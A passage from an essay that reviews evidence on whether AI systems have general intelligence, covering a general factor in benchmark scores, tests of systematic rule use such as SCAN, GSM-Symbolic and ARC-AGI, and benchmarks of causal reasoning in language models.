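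Krakauer also removed the first component from the 19 models' scores. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, and the average was −0.24, from which Krakauer concludes that, apart from the general factor, models gain some abilities at the expense of others. But arithmetic almost guarantees a negative average. When five benchmarks have nearly equal weights in the first component, what remains of a model's scores must add up to nearly zero, so if one remainder is high, the others must be low on average. If the remainders also vary by equal amounts, their average correlation must be about −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics still correlated with difficult science questions at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming at 0.53.

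The paper's claim of a positive manifold also needs a correction. It states in one place that all 28 correlations among six benchmarks are positive, but six benchmarks have only 15 correlations. The 28 belong to a different set of eight benchmarks, in which the lowest correlation is 0.42. Among the six, programming and MMLU-Pro correlated at just 0.04, which is so close to zero that adding a single model could make it negative.

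### Shared architecture and prediction

Some people doubt that a general factor means much for machines. In people, it summarises differences between brains with the same basic plan. Everyone who takes a vocabulary test has human memory and attention, so correlations between scores found in one group can be expected to hold in another. Artificial systems need not share a basic plan. AlphaGo was better than any human at Go and could do nothing else. If a sample contained as many specialised programs for Go, translation and recognising faces as general-purpose models, the positive correlations between benchmark scores might well disappear.

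This argument is right about machines in general. It is weaker for the models in these studies, because nearly all of them use the same basic architecture, the *transformer*, and learn from overlapping collections of text. We may learn something about that family of systems from their general factor, but it can't be a universal scale for all possible AIs.

The tests may also be too similar. The LessWrong post *contra alexander on the bitter lesson and iq* objects to a standard example of general intelligence, the correlation of 0.72 between the mathematical and verbal parts of the SAT, an American university entrance test. Both parts rely on language and reasoning, so it isn't surprising that people who do well on one do well on the other. The same objection applies to sets of benchmarks that consist only of written questions, though less to a collection like Zeng and Papailiopoulos's, which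 includes images, programming and operating other software.

When another LessWrong post, *there is no iq for ai*, denied that AI has anything like an IQ, a commenter replied with Ilić's figure of 85 per cent. A shared trend alone could produce that figure. Better evidence is that the general factor can predict scores nobody has yet measured. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used five known scores for each of 27 models to predict the rest, relying only on data from before that model's release. Half of their predictions were within 4.8 percentage points of the actual score. This is accurate enough to distinguish a strong model from a weak one, but two leading models often differ by less.

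This makes the general factor useful, whatever produces it. But predictions would also work in the example of coding and law, where no ability is shared. A model that scores 20 in coding will score 20 or 40 in law, and one that scores 80 in coding will score 60 or 80. Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted new models' results on familiar benchmarks, using relationships between those benchmarks that they had learned from older models, whereas a shared ability should also help with kinds of task that no developer has prepared for.

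Epoch AI proposes testing this by checking whether an unusual benchmark that could not have been in the models' training data correlates with the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on. Haznitrama and colleagues came fairly close to such a test by adapting three psychological tests, of matrix reasoning, spatial working memory and switching between rules, for ten models from 2025. The models' overall results correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, as one would expect if the general factor extends to unfamiliar tests.

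The picture version of Raven's matrices was an exception, correlating at only 0.09 with the models' average on the standard benchmarks, even though matrix tests come close to measuring g in people. Many of the models had trouble reading the pictures, so the result may reflect poor vision more than poor reasoning. It also comes from only ten models, so the data are compatible with any true correlation from about −0.6 to 0.7.

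## Tests of whether AI systems apply rules to new symbols

A model may do well on a benchmark because it has learned a rule, or only because its training included similar questions. To find out which, researchers keep the rule and change the words, numbers or shapes it applies to. A system that manipulates variables should do about as well as before, since it only has to give its variables new values.

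These tests grew out of an argument that predates language models, over whether neural networks can manipulate variables at all. A neural network is a set of simple units that pass signals to one another. It learns by adjusting the strengths of the connections between them.

### The case against networks

In 1988 Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* that a theory of the mind needs more than such units. They observed that anyone who can think "John loves Mary" can also think "Mary loves John". They called this *systematicity*, meaning that anyone who can have one thought can also have others with related contents.

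Fodor and Pylyshyn explained systematicity by proposing that thoughts have parts. If a mind forms the thought "John loves Mary" by combining separate symbols for John, Mary and loving according to a rule, it can use the same symbols and rule to form "Mary loves John". A network need not have such parts, so an engineer could build one with a unit that becomes active for "John loves Mary" and no unit for the reverse. Since systematicity seems to be universal among people, Fodor and Pylyshyn thought it must follow from how the mind is organised, not from what each person happens to learn. They concluded that the mind works with structured symbols. They allowed that the brain could still be a network, but only in the sense that a computer running a symbolic program is a collection of transistors.

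This argument concerns what an architecture guarantees, so it allows that a particular network might be systematic. Symbols alone don't guarantee systematicity either, because a programmer could write a symbolic program that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Symbols make systematicity easy to achieve, but the program's rules must also apply to all of them.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a more specific argument in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*. Suppose a network with four inputs and four outputs, each either 0 or 1, has to learn to copy its input. An experimenter trains it only on even binary numbers, such as 0010 and 1010, and then gives it 1111. People who see the same examples usually answer 1111, but the network tends to answer 1110.

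In the simplest network of this kind, training changes each connection in proportion to

(correct output − actual output) × input

The last digit of an even binary number is always 0. The last input was therefore 0 throughout training, so the product was also 0 and the connections from that input never changed. The network learned to keep its last output at 0 because that was always correct. Learning to copy the first three digits didn't help with the fourth, since each output has its own connections.

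Marcus concluded that a mind needs operations over variables, such as "copy x, whatever x is", and that the popular networks of the time lacked them. He did not rule out other networks having them. A network would copy any number, for example, if one unit held the entire number and passed it on unchanged.

An experiment that Marcus and others published in 1999 suggests that people have something like this ability very early. Seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to syllables in a pattern such as "ga ti ga". They then heard new syllables, either in the same pattern ("wo fe wo") or in a different one ("wo fe fe"), and 15 of the 16 infants paid attention longer to the different one. Other researchers soon built networks that behaved similarly, which led to a dispute over whether those networks used variables without making them explicit.

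The copying example applies less well to today's language models. A transformer uses the same connections for every position in a text, so what it learns about copying a word in one place can help it copy a word in another.

### Invented commands and grammars, 2017 to 2023

Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested the argument about systematicity experimentally in *Generalization without systematicity* (2017). They created SCAN, a set of about 20,000 simple commands paired with the actions that carry them out. For example, "jump twice" is paired with JUMP JUMP. They tested recurrent networks, which read a command one word at a time. These networks were then the leading design for translation but are now obsolete for that purpose.

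| Commands in the test | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 99.8% |
| Commands that need longer sequences of actions than any in training | 20.8% |
| Combinations with "jump", after training on "jump" only by itself | 1.2% |

In the last test, the network had learned "walk twice", "run twice" and "jump" but could not carry out "jump twice". People find this easy. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) points out that someone who hears that "dax" is a verb can use it in "dax twice and then dax again" without knowing what it means.

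Critics questioned the test because training gives a network little basis for treating "jump" like "walk" if "jump" only appears alone. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN doesn't necessarily test strong generalisation, and added the reverse task of working out the command from the actions. Networks that did well on one task did not always do well on the other.

*Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) met the first objection by using only words that the networks had seen in many combinations. The networks often generalised well, but they got only about 2 per cent of commands containing "around right" correct when they had seen none of these in training. Convolutional networks, a different kind of network, did better on SCAN. But according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

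One remedy was to build some structure into the network. The network in the 2019 paper about "dax" processed word order separately from word meaning and did much better than other recurrent networks. In 2023 Lake and Baroni showed that suitable training could be enough without such built-in structure. They taught 25 people an invented language from 14 examples. "Dax" might stand for a red circle and "fep" for "three times", so that "dax fep" meant three red circles. The participants interpreted new phrases correctly 81 per cent of the time.

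Lake and Baroni then trained an ordinary transformer on 100,000 small grammars, with the meanings of the words changing from one grammar to the next. The network therefore had to infer what a word like "dax" meant from the examples given each time. It got 82 per cent of the new phrases right, while GPT-4, then OpenAI's best language model, got at most 58 per cent. With similar training, it also made errors on fewer than 1 per cent of the "jump" commands in SCAN.

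This is good evidence that a network can become systematic without special parts for handling symbols. It doesn't answer the argument about guarantees, since the same network would have failed without this training. The network also got every command wrong when the answer had to be longer than those in training. It could not produce a symbol outside its fixed vocabulary, so in effect its variables could take new values only from that vocabulary.

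### Changed numbers and altered alphabets

By 2024 language models could solve most school arithmetic problems, and researchers wanted to know whether they had learned the methods or memorized the problems. For *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple took 100 problems from a well-known benchmark, replaced the names and numbers with variables, and generated 50 versions of each. They also made versions that needed two more steps, and others that included an irrelevant detail. In one of these, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 190, but several models subtracted the five small ones.

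| Model (all from 2024) | Original problems | New names and numbers | Two extra steps | Irrelevant detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 79% | 42% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 95% | 88% | 63% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 93% | 94% | 77% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating steps from their training data instead of reasoning. The results support this better for Gemma, a small model, than for GPT-4o, which did almost as well when the names and numbers were changed. In a 2025 reply, Desi Ivanova and others pointed out that some variation is due to chance. If a model's true accuracy is 79 per cent, its score on a set of 100 problems will typically vary by √(0.79 × 0.21 ÷ 100), or about 4 percentage points. Some of the new numbers were also larger, which makes the arithmetic harder even for someone who knows the method. But nearly all the models did worse on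 the new versions, which chance alone can't explain.

The irrelevant details caused many more errors. Such details can also mislead people, whom Mirzadeh and colleagues did not test. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 primary-school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, and asked how old the captain was. Of these pupils, 76 combined the numbers to get an age. These mistakes are failures to understand which quantities belong in a calculation, but a solver can make them and still be able to put new values into a rule.

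In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, matched or outperformed university students on analogy puzzles such as this one: if "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", what should "i j k l" change to? The usual answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then changed the alphabet. If "e" and "m" trade places, and the puzzle shows the new order, the letter after "l" is "e", so the answer becomes "i j k e". With altered alphabets, people still gave about three-quarters of the expected answers, while GPT-4 gave fewer than half. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models relied on familiar sequences.

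Webb and colleagues replied that GPT-4 had trouble counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which is a different weakness from failing to see an analogy. When they let it write and run a program to do the counting, it did about as well as people. To write that program, GPT-4 had to express the rule in terms of whatever alphabet the puzzle gave, so the result is fairly strong evidence that it had grasped the rule. But people needed no program, and this older model was worse than they were at carrying out a rule reliably. Many participants in Duncan and colleagues' experiments similarly failed to follow rules they could state.

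### Filling slots in learned procedures

Ruthenis accepted in 2023 that language models can use new symbols, but denied that this makes them generally intelligent. If a prompt gives the variable "vulpnftj" the value −1 and asks for the result of a sum containing it, a model can answer correctly even though the name was almost certainly not in its training data. Ruthenis argues that training has produced a procedure with empty slots for a name and a value, which the model fills in.

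On this reading, models have such procedures at many levels of abstraction, from handling variable names and arithmetic equations to equations in general and mathematical reasoning as a whole. A prompt selects the right procedures and fills their slots. The procedures can be combined in a vast number of ways, but only training can create a new one. In psychometric terms, Ruthenis thought the models had enormous crystallised knowledge but no fluid reasoning. They had made no scientific breakthroughs, and their ideas seemed stale.

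Ruthenis concedes more to the models than Marcus did. Manipulating a variable means being able to fill a slot with any value, so SCAN and GSM-Symbolic test an ability that Ruthenis already grants. To test the rest of the claim, researchers need problems whose rules the solver has to discover. Even then the evidence may be unclear, because, as Ruthenis noted, a model might play a new game well just because the game resembled others in its training. Ruthenis also noted that there may be only a limited number of fundamentally different kinds of problem. If so, a large enough stock of procedures would amount to general intelligence.

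### Puzzles with unstated rules

The best-known tests of this kind are the three versions of ARC-AGI. François Chollet, who defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, published the first in 2019. A task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, then change a new grid in the same way. For example, the largest shape might always take the colour of the smallest. The new grid can contain other shapes and colours, so the solver needs a rule that applies to whichever shape is largest.

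ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, has the same format, but its tasks combine several rules or make one rule depend on another. ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple games on a grid, without instructions. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a player has to explore, infer the goal, build a model of how the game works, and plan.

| Version | People | AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64% on average | Claude Opus 4.8: 92.5% |
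| ARC-AGI-2 | About 60% on average | Yi-Chia Chen's system: 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Some people solved each game | GPT-6.2 Astra: 100% with its reasoning kept between moves, 70.3% without; Claude Fable 5.2: 81.2% without |

The Opus figure comes from ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, and the figures for the other systems come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). The comparison is rough because people and machines did not always attempt the same tasks, but the best systems now do at least as well as a typical person on all three versions.

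AI systems improved very quickly on the ARC-AGI tests. In 2025 the winner of the ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 24 per cent, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) judged that the reasoning of the leading models was still limited by what their training had covered. That December, ARC Prize reported a score of 37.6 per cent for the best commercial model. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) recounts that every leading model scored below 1 per cent when ARC-AGI-3 appeared in March 2026. By September GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 per cent in the standard setup and 99.9 per cent in one that OpenAI designed.

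Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many actions a player needs. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, and it compares a model with the median person among those who completed each level. It originally used the second-best person for comparison. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this gave too much weight to lucky runs, but the new standard is also easier to meet. With OpenAI's setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

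The two setups differ mostly in what the model can remember. In the standard one, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, while OpenAI's also preserves its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* reported that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8 per cent on the games, even though it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the model improved when it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories.

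Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits the surrounding software with the higher score. This claim seems too strong, because the software gave the model no information about the rules of any game, and people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard score is still informative, since it shows that the model was much worse at choosing what to write down than at working out the games.

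These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that only training can produce new procedures. Astra's notes contained a shorthand it had made up for the game. One entry gave the player's position and state as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which explicitly binds a symbol to a current value. In a separate test where it could run programs, Astra wrote one to navigate a maze, then others to handle guards and moving patrols, and it checked its predictions against what happened.

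*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) gives a clearer case because the method is public. The system uses an open language model and does not train on the test games. During a game it tries a few actions at a time, records which rules it has confirmed or ruled out, and saves reusable scripts. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard, and a related system scored 87.22 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

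Ruthenis could reply that the system learned how to form and test hypotheses in training, and that the rules of each game only fill slots in that procedure. That may be true, but it would be equally true of a scientist who learned the experimental method at university. If slot-filling includes using one procedure to create others, then saying that a system only fills slots no longer identifies a limit on what it can learn to do.

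A better objection is that the games all have fixed rules, definite goals and no element of chance, and that developers can practise on public examples. ARC Prize does not regard Astra as generally intelligent, partly because the games leave out much of the real world's complexity.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics provides problems that nobody designed as tests. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, implies that the number of primes below x never differs from a certain smooth formula's prediction by much more than √x. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

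The proof was 17 million lines long in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge had guided the approach but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*.

Language models have now made breakthroughs, although Ruthenis's statement that they had made none was a reasonable description of 2023. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the company's models also solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Whatever their limits, these systems can produce more than small variations on what people have already written.

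The proof is also relevant to whether Claude can manipulate variables. Every line applies general rules to particular symbols, and Lean would reject a line that confused two of them, so a correct proof of this length contains a very large number of correct bindings of variables to symbols. But because Lean also filters out mistakes, the finished proof doesn't show how often Claude made them. Claude might be much less reliable on a task where nothing checks its work, such as advising someone on a contract.

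It is also unclear how much a proof shows about the ability to create new concepts. The only conclusive test that Ruthenis proposed in 2023 was inventing a new field of science on the spot, which is different from solving an existing problem, even one that takes new ideas. Faisal reports that ARC Prize will draw a similar distinction in ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require inventing ideas instead of applying known ones.

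### Different methods behind similar scores

Marcus (2026), who has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models, says in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that he finds it vindicating to see Astra write them down for the games. He adds that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the ability is or how the system works. The vindication is only partial, because a network produced the symbolic notes and its designers may not have given it any special machinery for symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the network has come to implement a symbolic system, while their opponents could say that it has learned to do without one and uses written symbols as people use pencil and paper.

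Scores don't show which of these descriptions is right, because very different programs can solve some of the same puzzles. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules to explain the grids. It solved 13 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Faisal mentions a small network, trained from scratch, that scored 36 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard. The first program manipulates variables by design, but the small network's score doesn't show whether it does.

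## Tests of causal understanding in AI systems

When a language model explains why mountain towns are colder than towns by the sea, it may be using a causal model in which altitude affects temperature, or it may be repeating a sentence from an encyclopedia. In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) argue that it is repeating text. Scientists can discover the effect of altitude by analysing measurements from many places, but a model trained on Wikipedia can learn it from text that already states it. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that language models answer a causal question correctly only when their training text contained the fact.

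Researchers can't easily check whether an AI system is only repeating causal facts from its training text, because they would have to search the text for every fact. But they can test for a causal model in other ways. They can replace the variables' names with invented words, so that the system has no memorized statements to repeat. They can ask about a world where smoking prevents cancer, a question to which a system without a causal model will tend to give the real-world answer. They can also ask the system to find the cause of a fault that nobody has written about, which requires it to choose its own interventions.

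### The first benchmarks

In 2023 Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models outperformed earlier methods on questions about what would have happened under different circumstances. Zhao, Yan and Hu point out in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) that these questions were simple, each giving one premise and asking what would have happened without it. Zhang, Bauer and colleagues concluded in *Understanding Causality with Large Language Models* (2023) that models could answer from existing causal knowledge, as a group of experts might, but could not yet discover new knowledge satisfactorily.

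*Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark of more than 200,000 questions that require no factual knowledge of the variables. For example, given a closed system of three variables in which A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, a model must decide whether it follows that A directly causes C.

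"Closed" means that there are no hidden variables. The PC algorithm, a standard method for inferring causes from correlations, starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent. Here that leaves A linked to C and C linked to B. The two links can point in four combinations of directions:

| Possible structure | Would A and B correlate? |
|---|---|
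| A → C → B | Yes |
| A ← C ← B | Yes |
| A ← C → B | Yes |
| A → C ← B | No |

Only the last structure fits, so A directly causes C. If A and B had been correlated but independent given the value of C, the other three structures would all have fitted, and the conclusion would not follow.

GPT-4 answered 65 per cent of the test questions correctly, but it would have got 85 per cent by always answering no. Jin and colleagues also trained smaller models on the task. The best scored 95 out of 100 on a measure that combines the share of valid conclusions a model accepts with the share of its accepted conclusions that are valid. Its score fell to 55 when the researchers rephrased the conclusions, and to 68 when they relabelled the variables A, B and C as Z, Y and X, so it had partly learned the wording instead of the rules.

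Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) had more success in *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* by asking models to carry out the PC algorithm one step at a time. This improved five models' performance, and the results held up when the researchers changed the names or the phrasing. Splitting up matrix problems similarly helped people with low fluid intelligence.

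### Changing the names of the variables

A problem in CLadder, another benchmark from 2023, consists of a causal diagram described in words, some probabilities and a yes-or-no question at one of Pearl's three levels (seeing, doing and imagining). In one problem, an alarm rings 42 per cent of the time for people who do not drink coffee and 66 per cent of the time for those who do, and the question is whether drinking coffee will make the alarm more likely to ring.

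In *Caliper*, Yu and Zhou (2026) replaced the names in such questions with placeholders like X₁ and kept the numbers the same. They tested 14 downloadable models, ranging from 3.8 billion to about a trillion parameters. On questions about interventions, the average accuracy of the nine largest fell from 64 to 57.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Among the five smaller models, accuracy fell by 21 percentage points on questions about vaccines and 12 on questions about smoking, but rose by 9 on questions about water. This suggests that the models relied on what people often write about vaccines and smoking.

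On two benchmarks of everyday causal questions, the largest models' accuracy fell much further, from 92 to 62 per cent and from 81 to 63 per cent. These figures are less informative because Yu and Zhou replaced every noun. If "the man dropped the glass on the stone floor" becomes "the X₁ dropped the X₂ on the X₃", nobody can tell whether anything broke. Even on CLadder, the replacement sometimes garbled the question, as in the coffee example, which still mentioned people who "drink coffee" but then asked about the effect of "X₂ coffee". Yu and Zhou acknowledge the problem but doubt that it explains most of the drop in accuracy, which occurred mainly on particular topics and types of question.

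The models also had to answer immediately, without reasoning first. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, lost only 3 points on CLadder. More recent results are better. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94 per cent on CLadder questions with nonsense words and 95 per cent on questions that contradict common sense, about the same as on ordinary ones. A model that only repeated causal claims from its training text should have done worse on both.

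### Shortcuts in generated questions

Clarke and colleagues nevertheless doubt that high scores on CLadder show causal reasoning. A program generates the questions from templates, which leaves patterns in them. For instance, one can answer the coffee question by comparing 42 with 66 and noticing the word "more", without looking at the causal diagram. In one of the ten question types, the answer depends only on whether the question contains the word "not".

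To see how far such patterns go, Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple program that combines many decision trees. It saw only superficial features, such as the length of the question, certain words, and which of the first two probabilities was larger. They also tested it and the GPT models on CounterBench, a separate benchmark of questions about what would have happened otherwise:

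| | All of CLadder | CLadder's deterministic "what if" questions | CounterBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% | 79.1% |
| GPT-5.5 without reasoning | 81.4% | 70.1% | 51.9% |
| GPT-5.5 with reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol without reasoning | 84.4% | 72.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% | 52.1% |

When Clarke and colleagues deleted the background and causal diagram from CLadder questions, five leading models' accuracy fell by at most 4.2 points. Deleting the probabilities made the answers impossible to calculate, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. Small changes in wording could affect accuracy more. After "hard" was deleted from "hard-working" in one question, GPT-5.2 went from always answering correctly to almost always being wrong. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely learned CLadder's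 patterns from copies of its questions in their training data.

This shows that a good CLadder score is weak evidence of causal reasoning, but not that the models do none. A person who saw only the two numbers about coffee would also guess yes, and would usually be right on questions like that. A model could therefore do well without the diagram even if it normally uses one. Reasoning before answering also raised GPT-5.5's score by 13 points, which memorised patterns don't obviously explain, since the model's training data was the same either way. The patterns the random forest found don't explain the 94 per cent on deterministic "what if" questions either, since the forest did no better than chance on those.

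The CounterBench scores are harder to dismiss. They may mean that the models' skill doesn't transfer, as Clarke and colleagues think. But it is odd for a model to answer nearly all such questions correctly on one benchmark and do no better than a coin toss on another, where a crude classifier gets 79 per cent. The models may instead have interpreted the questions differently from their writers. Reading the models' reasoning on individual questions would help to settle this.

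### Knowing when data cannot give an answer

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) tested twelve models as data analysts that could write and run programs. Each task combined an invented story, a table of simulated data and a question. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and irrigation erodes the soil. The soil's drainage, which nobody has measured, affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much soil they lose.

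An analyst has to decide whether they can estimate the effect of irrigation from the data. As with the barking dog and the neighbour's light, more data of the same kind may not help. The analyst can use the subsidy, which affects erosion only through irrigation, to estimate irrigation's average effect, but only under a further assumption, for example that irrigation erodes every field equally. Without such an assumption, the right response is to decline to answer.

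All twelve models reconstructed the causal diagrams from the stories almost perfectly. They differed much more in the decisions they made with them, which include whether to answer:

| Model | Correct decisions, realistic exam | Correct decisions, hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 84% |
| GLM 5.3 | 73% | 73% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 69% |
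| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79% | 65% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 47% |

Claude's lower score on the realistic exam is partly due to safety refusals, which counted as failures. The researchers excluded stories that triggered refusals from the hard exam.

The models' most common reasoning error was to treat an unmeasurable effect as measurable. Usually, something like the subsidy had made the effect unmeasurable. Even models that answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly declined only about half of the unanswerable ones. The models were also overconfident in their estimates. Ranges that should have contained the true value 95 per cent of the time did so less often. In three-quarters of the misses, the range was in the right place but too narrow. GPT-6 Astra made the best decisions on the hard exam but came fourth overall, because its ranges were poor when the measurements were very noisy.

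### Choosing experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests models on experiments they run themselves, rather than on someone else's data. The model has to repair a failing production system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, which has about 25 controls. It can run 15 experiments. In each, it can record 400 units as they are or change any of the controls on a new batch of 400. It then recommends a repair and explains the fault. The story is realistic, but the researchers assigned the controls' effects at random, so a model can't find the cause by remembering what usually helps a greenhouse.

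A repair counts as working if it achieves at least 90 per cent of the improvement from the best known repair. The model also has to identify the misleading correlations, the direction of each relevant control's effect, and a measurement that reflects the hidden cause. On average over three runs, GPT-6 Astra met both requirements in 43 per cent of the systems, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the downloadable models stayed below 4 per cent.

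Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each investigation got. These are the figures from each model's first run:

| Step | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a relevant control by itself | 94% | 59% | 55% |
| Also moved it in the helpful direction | 89% | 44% | 49% |
| Tried a working repair | 50% | 39% | 20% |
| Recommended a working repair | 50% | 39% | 20% |
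| Also explained the fault | 41% | 17% | 11% |

Models that tried a working repair almost always recommended it, so they could recognise success. Astra mainly struggled to find the right strength or combination of controls, while Claude often did not test a relevant control separately to isolate its effect. No model repaired more than 6 per cent of the systems with two independent causes.

Finding a repair takes less causal understanding than one might think. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them repaired 51 per cent of the systems, compared with 53 per cent for Astra, but it explained the faults poorly. Astra also repaired 56 per cent of the systems in which following the correlation would have made things worse, because a control that seemed to reduce output had to be turned up, or the reverse. It had no existing answers to repeat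 for these systems.

Some failures were due to limited memory. Models normally received only their latest result and their own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave Astra the full history, its success rate rose from 41 to 56 per cent. Keeping its reasoning similarly helped it on ARC-AGI-3.

In a separate set of tasks, the question specified which effect or decision mattered. Gemini 3.1 Pro got up to 90 per cent of these right, although it almost never completed a repair. Astra was the best at repairs but got at most 77 per cent right with only four turns per task. Answering a causal question is evidently a different skill from working out which question to ask.

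It is hard to say how people would compare with the models, because Clarke and colleagues compared the models with a random forest and Chen and colleagues compared them with scripts. People do have trouble with some of the same things. The academics in Halford and colleagues' experiment struggled when four variables interacted, and many adults in Silva's experiment avoided a harmless hole because it looked like a trap. A model's failure to repair a system with two causes is therefore poor evidence that it reasons less well than a person.

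### Teaching causal reasoning with simulators

Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) asked in *CauSim* whether training could improve causal reasoning when a model already knows all the rules. Suppose a tumour's size in millimetres is the patient's growth tendency minus three times the level of a blocking protein, and a drug raises that level from 0 to 2. An untreated patient with a 10-millimetre tumour must have a growth tendency of 10. With the drug, the tumour would have measured 10 − 3 × 2, or 4 millimetres.

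Real patients can't provide such answers, because nobody sees what would have happened to them otherwise. A program can, since one can run it again with the drug added. Astorga and colleagues had language models write simulators of up to ten variables, adding one variable at a time. They then trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters, on simulators whose variables had meaningless four-letter names:

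| Model | New simulators with meaningless names | Simulators of medical systems |
|---|---|---|
| 3-billion-parameter model before training | 15% | 18% |
| The same model after training | 39% | 31% |
| 7-billion-parameter model without this training | 22% | 29% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45% | 61% |

The scores are low partly because a model had to work out the value of every variable, not only the one in question. The trained model improved on medical systems even though it had never seen a medical simulator, so it must have learned something more general than the nonsense words. But the gain was only about half as large on medical systems, so much of the skill did not transfer. The model also improved on medical systems described in ordinary language and on problems written by other researchers. In a separate experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much from simulators it had written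 as from those written by GPT-5.

### Learning about interventions from text

A language model learns mostly by predicting text, which is a form of observation. The causal hierarchy theorem implies that observations alone almost never determine what interventions would do. This seems to imply that no amount of text could teach a model what causes what.

Zečević and colleagues found a "loop hole" in this argument, which is that text can state causal facts. A reader can't tell from records of barking and lights whether the dog affects the neighbour. But if the neighbour wrote in a diary that the light came on as often as ever while the dog was away, a reader can infer that barking makes little difference. The reader has only observed the diary, but the entry describes the result of an intervention. Medical journals, repair manuals and cookbooks contain millions of such reports.

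Zečević and colleagues don't think this amounts to understanding, which they associate with learning from the measurements themselves. That seems too strict, since most people who know that smoking causes cancer have never analysed the data. It also fits badly with their own definition, under which a model is causal with respect to a question if it can answer with the right fact about interventions, wherever that fact came from. They are right that text contains both true and false causal claims, and that a model may learn both. Facts learned from text also don't help a model answer questions about a system that nobody has described.

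To find the causes in a system that no text describes, a model needs methods rather than facts, such as changing one thing at a time. Text describes these methods, and a model that can act can apply them. The causes in ACED's greenhouses and data centres were randomly assigned, so no text could have contained the answers, and the models that found them did so by intervening. The strong version of the parrot thesis is therefore false for the best recent models. It may still fairly describe many answers that models give without reasoning or experimenting, including most of those in Yu and Zhou's study.

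### How well the evidence supports each level

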